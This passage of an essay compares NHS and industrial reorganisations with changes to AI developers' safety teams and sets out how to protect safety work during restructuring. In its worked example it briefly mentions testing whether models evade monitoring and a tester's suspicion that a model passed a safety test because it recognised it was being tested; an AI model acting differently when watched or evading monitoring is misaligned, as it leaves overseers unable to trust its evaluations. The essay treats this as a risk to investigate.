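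Restructuring should cause shorter delays at AI developers than in the NHS. Many staff at integrated care boards have spent months wondering whether they would keep their jobs, whereas, according to Constantin, apparently nobody at OpenAI lost a job in the changes to Preparedness. A private company can also change a reporting line in a day and change it back a month later, without waiting for Parliament. If each of OpenAI's changes had set work back by 18 months, as the London mergers did, changes nine months apart would have left its safety teams no undisturbed time, which is hard to reconcile with the review of Astra.

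Shorter delays can still be dangerous because a developer works to a faster timetable. A three-week distraction would hardly matter to a hospital inspector whose visits are years apart, but at OpenAI's rate of releases up to February 2026, three weeks would include at least one model update on average. Safety staff can hold up a release until they finish their review, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, but each delay costs the company money and the staff have to defend it.

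Change fatigue probably takes a different form at AI developers than in the NHS. A worn-out commissioner in Staffordshire has few other local employers who need her skills, so she may stay and keep her doubts to herself. An AI safety researcher can often move to a rival, a research group or a university, so more of the harm at AI developers should appear as resignations and less as silence or sick leave. Some staff may stay anyway, because those with shares in a company that is about to float have a motive to avoid trouble until they can sell. This is a guess, since no published study has used the Change Fatigue Scale on OpenAI's staff.

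In the NHS surveys, fatigue is hard to separate from fear of redundancy, which should matter less at a growing company. If safety staff at OpenAI were exhausted after several reorganisations in which everyone kept a job, that would be better evidence of fatigue from repeated change than any in the NHS surveys. Outsiders are unlikely to see such evidence soon, because most of what the public knows about morale at OpenAI comes from people who have left or who speak anonymously. In the NHS, by contrast, Parliament can summon officials and auditors can count vacancies.

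The two cases are most alike in culture. Francis blamed the failures at Stafford more on the board's pursuit of targets than on the merging of commissioners. Robinson also pointed to culture and to the pressure of the next launch. Commercial competition may affect OpenAI as government targets affected Stafford, and reorganisation may make the effects harder to notice.

Competition also makes the effect of reorganisation harder to measure at OpenAI than in the NHS. Ministers merged primary care trusts in 2006 for reasons that had little to do with how busy Stafford's wards were. Chen reorganised OpenAI's safety teams because the company was training and releasing models faster, and faster releases alone can rush reviewers and drive people to resign. Hurried reviews would therefore tend to follow reorganisations at OpenAI even if the reorganisations did no harm. Better evidence would come from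 a safety team reorganised during a quiet period, or from a team left alone during a busy period.

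## How to protect safety work during a reorganisation

In 1992 a fire killed five employees of Hickson & Welch, a chemical company in the north of England, during the cleaning of a vessel containing potentially unstable sludge. The company had recently reorganised, and inexperienced team leaders reporting to an overworked area manager had arranged the cleaning. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the fire as the opening example in its 2003 guidance, *Organisational change and major accident hazards*. HSE's web page *Why is organisational change an issue?* still lists that document as core guidance for sites where a major accident could happen.

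Management of change is the practice of assessing the hazards of a planned change before making it, and the guidance applies it to organisational changes. Chemical plant operators already did this before altering equipment, but HSE found that many took less care when altering the organisation, partly because the effects are harder to foresee.

### How management of change works

A reorganisation may produce an unsafe structure, and the move may be dangerous even if the new structure is sound. To assess the new structure, HSE tells employers to list everyone the change affects and every task they do, including tasks outside their main job, such as a role in an emergency. The employer then matches each task to a person in the new organisation. This shows which tasks nobody has been assigned, who needs training, and whose combined workload is too heavy. At Stafford, this exercise would have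 shown that nobody was responsible for following up the 2006 review of children's emergency care.

Staff have to help make the list, because some of what keeps a site safe is not written down. The employer should also work through a few realistic emergencies on paper, since enough staff for a normal day may be too few for an emergency.

The most important rule for the transition is not to cut staff or reorganise until the necessary safety actions are complete. HSE warns that workload usually rises during the transition, even when the aim is to employ fewer people. Employers should start measuring warning signs, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs, before the change to provide a baseline. They should review the results six months to a year afterwards, because the damage can be slow to appear, and be ready to reverse the change.

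Most of this is advice, but nuclear sites must follow a stricter version by law. *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains the licence condition that governs reorganisations. The operator must classify each change by its importance to safety and document why it is safe. ONR can order the operator to halt a reorganisation, and the operator then needs ONR's consent to resume it.

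ONR also tells inspectors to watch for "salami slicing", in which an operator splits a large reorganisation into a series of small ones that each attract little scrutiny. An inspector applying this to OpenAI would ask whether each of its four changes to safety teams between May 2024 and July 2026 was reasonable, and what effect they had together.

The industry's manual, *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, 2025), describes how operators make this manageable. Each site keeps a register of the posts and skills it needs for safety, and notes which jobs only one person can do. Replacing someone with an equally qualified person usually needs no assessment. A minor change within a department gets an independent review, while large-scale outsourcing of safety work needs the regulator's agreement. Managers can set "hold points",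 where a reorganisation stops until they have evidence that the last stage went well. The manual lists change fatigue among the risks to assess, so a site that has just finished one reorganisation may have reason to postpone the next.

These rules are based on accidents and inspectors' experience. HSE gives no figures comparing sites that follow its advice with sites that don't, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

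### The NHS handovers of 2013

The NHS tried something similar when the government abolished primary care trusts and strategic health authorities in 2013. In earlier reorganisations, outgoing bodies had formally handed over their finances and buildings, but not what they knew about the quality of care. The National Quality Board's *Maintaining and improving quality during the transition* (2011) required a formal handover of that knowledge too, and its *How to* guide (2012) gave detailed instructions for preparing one.

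| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 June 2012 | Primary care trust clusters send their handover plans to the regional authorities |
| 30 June 2012 | The four regional clusters send their own plans to a national team |
| End of September 2012 | Outgoing bodies aim to finish a first version of their handover documents |
| October to December 2012 | The national team visits the regional clusters to check plans and documents |
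| March 2013 | Outgoing boards approve the final documents in public, and senior staff from the old and new bodies meet |
| 1 April 2013 | Responsibility passes to the new bodies |
| After 1 April 2013 | Each new board adopts the document at its first public meeting and agrees a plan of action |

Many of the instructions address failures that Francis had heard about at Stafford. The medical and nursing directors of the outgoing body had to sign the document, and the new body had an equal duty to find out about anything missing. Staff with important knowledge were to leave contact details. Senior staff were to set aside at least half a day to talk, partly to pass on worries they could not prove. The meeting notes would list the topics without recording every word.

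The board had learned some of this from a trial run in 2011, when the outgoing bodies first formed clusters. Staff found the conversations more valuable than the documents. They also found that too much information was as unhelpful as too little. The documents generally covered acute hospitals well, but the board wanted better information on other services, including mental health and prison health care.

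National officials checked that regions were following the instructions. According to the National Quality Board's *General Update* (2012), they had visited every region a second time by August and were still assessing the results. But a region could follow the instructions without its successor learning anything useful, as happened in Liverpool.

Kirkup (2018), in *Report of the Liverpool Community Health Independent Review*, investigated a trust that ran community services, such as district nursing, and the health care at Liverpool's prison. Deep cuts had left staff overstretched, and patients suffered more falls and pressure ulcers. The regional authority's long handover report of January 2013 raised no major concerns. Kirkup found that it largely restated the trust's own views. It was also meant to support the trust's application to become a foundation trust, so its writers had a reason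 to be positive.

The report went to the NHS Trust Development Authority, a new body with few staff and more than 100 trusts to supervise. One of its directors, Peter Blythin, had already questioned the Liverpool trust's plan to lose more than 500 mainly clinical staff. Kirkup found that something then turned "a red flag to green", but could not discover what. Officials described a transition with "too many players on the pitch", in which each body took the others' lack of concern as reassurance. At the prison, NHS England received little but financial data from the outgoing commissioner.

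Kirkup blamed the trust most, and thought the confusion of 2013 could not by itself explain why outside bodies missed the problems. Liverpool is also a single case, chosen because care there had failed. It shows that a handover can be misleading even when it is long and on time, but it doesn't show how many of the other handovers worked.

The trust's services later moved to other providers, and Kirkup recommended checking each service a year after its transfer. In *Kirkup Recommendation 6.8*, McCarthy and Kitching (2020) told NHS England's board how the region had responded. Such a check depends less on the quality of the original handover, because inspectors can look at the care patients are getting.

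### Decisions to make before the reorganisation

In 2013, Robert Francis recommended that ministers publish a risk assessment and allow public debate on it before accepting any major structural change to the health system. The assessment would cover whether the existing structure could achieve the same aim, how to preserve what staff knew, and who would do essential work during the transition. The Health Bill's impact assessment came after the government had announced the abolition of NHS England. Francis had also asked health organisations to report each year on their progress with his recommendations, but he wrote in *Expert Report of Sir Robert Francis KC* (2024) that these reviews had "effectively petered out".

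*How to abolish a public body* (Dalton, Amos and Gill, 2023), an Institute for Government report, reached similar conclusions from six abolitions and interviews with about 25 people involved. It advises ministers to consider first whether they could get what they want without abolishing anything. A minister who has lost confidence in a chief executive, for example, can usually replace that person directly. If ministers go ahead, they need a realistic timetable, an experienced transition team, and clarity throughout about who is responsible.

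The closure of the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of councils and NHS bodies in England, shows what can go wrong. By 2014 most of its work had ended or moved to private firms. Senior figures at the Commission told Dalton and colleagues that, according to an impact assessment, closing the rest would cost the public more in the long run. The government closed it anyway to "finish the job", and later promised to recreate some of its functions. The abolition of Jobcentre Plus, which ran job centres, went better. It removed duplicate posts and saved money, and some of those involved felt strongly that a smaller change would not have worked.

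The most useful lesson from the restructuring of NHS England and the integrated care boards is to decide what an organisation will do before deciding how many staff it needs. Stuart Hoddinott told the Health and Social Care Committee that the government should have done this for the boards, but it did the reverse. He was also sceptical that voluntary redundancy would keep good staff. He advised ministers to use the time before the merger to design a structure that would not need another reorganisation within a few years.

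In their joint report, Dayan and colleagues add that ministers have to balance speed against getting the basics right. A slow reorganisation prolongs uncertainty and cost, while a fast one can leave staff with new managers and no clear duties. Earlier mergers suggest that new leaders should be in place early. Hoddinott welcomed the fact that NHS England and the department already shared leaders for some functions, because this gave the staff below them some direction.

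### A worked example for an AI developer

For example, an AI developer might plan to divide its ten-person catastrophic-risk team among three research groups. To apply these lessons, it would list the team's duties before anyone moves.

| Duty | Who does it now | Who would inherit it | What the company must do before the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for help with biological weapons | Three biologists | Biology group | Run one test jointly with the new group |
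| Test models for hacking ability | Four security specialists | Cybersecurity group | Train a second person on the main test, because the only one who understands it is leaving |
| Test whether models evade monitoring | Two alignment researchers | Alignment group | Agree that tests must finish before each release |
| Assess risks that span several subjects | Head of the team | Nobody | Appoint a risk lead and a deputy |
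| Combine the results into one report per model | Head of the team | Nobody | Give this to the risk lead |
| Delay a release | Head of the team, who can go straight to the chief executive | Three group leads, who must go through the head of research | Let the risk lead hold a release until the chief executive decides in writing |
| Respond to emergencies at weekends | Whoever is free | Unclear | Put named people on a rota |

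It is clear who should take over the first three duties, because they match the research groups. The next three belonged to the head of the team and would disappear with that post. The company therefore appoints a risk lead who reports to the chief executive rather than to research. She has an overview of all the safety work, and her deputy covers for her when she is away.

Of the two open reviews, the old team finishes the one that is half done, even if that takes longer than the move. The biology group, joined by a tester from the old team, takes over the one that has not started.

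One tester also suspects that a model passed a safety test only because it recognised that it was being tested. She can't prove this and might leave it out of a written report, so she explains it to the risk lead in person, and they write down who will investigate and by when.

The company announces the plan on 1 March and publishes the list of duties to staff a week later. Someone from outside research then checks the list for mistakes. Until the end of April, the new groups work alongside the old team, which stays responsible for every decision. On 28 April everyone involved meets for half a day. On 30 April the chief executive checks whether the company has done everything in the last column, and postpones the move if it hasn't. The reviews follow at the end of October and a year after the move.

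At OpenAI's pace up to February 2026, an AI developer would release at least three model updates in the two months before the move. It can keep releasing models, but until the last day, the old team has to keep its power to delay them.

The company starts collecting four measures three months before the move and continues for a year afterwards.

| Measure | What a bad result could mean | How the figure could mislead |
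|---|---|---|
| Overdue safety reviews | The move has stalled the work | Reviewers may meet deadlines by testing less |
| Vacant posts, including those with interim heads | Nobody can plan long-term work | A newcomer may fill a post before being able to do the job |
| Concerns raised per review | Staff have stopped speaking up | The models may have fewer problems |
| Departures | Knowledge is leaving | One resignation is a tenth of the original team |

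The third measure has to be a rate, the number of concerns staff raise per review. Suppose staff raised 12 concerns in 10 reviews before the move and 15 concerns in 20 reviews afterwards. The total has risen by a quarter, but the number per review has fallen from 1.2 to 0.75. To find out why, the company can count the problems that customers and outside researchers discover after release. If those are increasing while staff raise fewer concerns per review, the reviewers are probably missing problems or keeping quiet about them.

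OpenAI's published rules cover parts of this plan, such as who makes the final decision on a model. But they let the company move its testers without publishing an update, whereas a nuclear operator would have to justify such a move first.

### When the precautions go wrong

Safety assessments can become a formality, as they did at the Liverpool trust. It planned to cut its costs by 15% in a year, when 4% is generally the most a trust can manage. It was supposed to assess how each cut would affect patients, but Kirkup found the assessments "grossly deficient". Managers had signed some of them off without the knowledge of the clinicians who provided the service. The Trust Development Authority asked whether the trust had done the assessments and accepted a yes without examining them in detail. At one point the finance director, who had set the savings targets, was also the executive responsible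 for clinical quality.

In Liverpool, somebody independent needed to read a few of the assessments and ask nurses whether they were true. More forms would not have helped. An AI developer could make a similar check by asking each new owner to name from memory the most serious unresolved risks. If the owner can't, the handover has failed, even if the documents are complete.

Precautions can also keep a bad structure in place, because a manager who dislikes a reorganisation can always find one more gap to close. Meanwhile, staff don't know whom they will be working for. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum warns against undue haste, but notes that very slow changes add to stress and workload. It wants minor changes approved promptly and with little bureaucracy. In the imaginary company, only a gap in a safety duty can postpone the move, and the chief executive has to make the decision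 on a fixed date.

Delaying a change is sometimes more dangerous than making it before the checks are done. If the head of a safety team is suppressing test results, the company should change the reporting line that day and work through the list of duties afterwards. The nuclear manual makes a similar allowance when someone leaves at short notice, because the operator may not be able to approve the change in advance.

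Some reorganisations are themselves the remedy for a safety problem, as the Care Quality Commission's return to specialist inspection teams was meant to be. HSE says that organisational change is often a chance to improve safety, for example by making it clearer who is responsible for what. Management of change need not get in the way of such improvements. London's stroke reorganisation was carefully planned, and it saved lives. With a list of duties, OpenAI could move safety staff closer to researchers but would have to name someone outside research who can still hold up a release.
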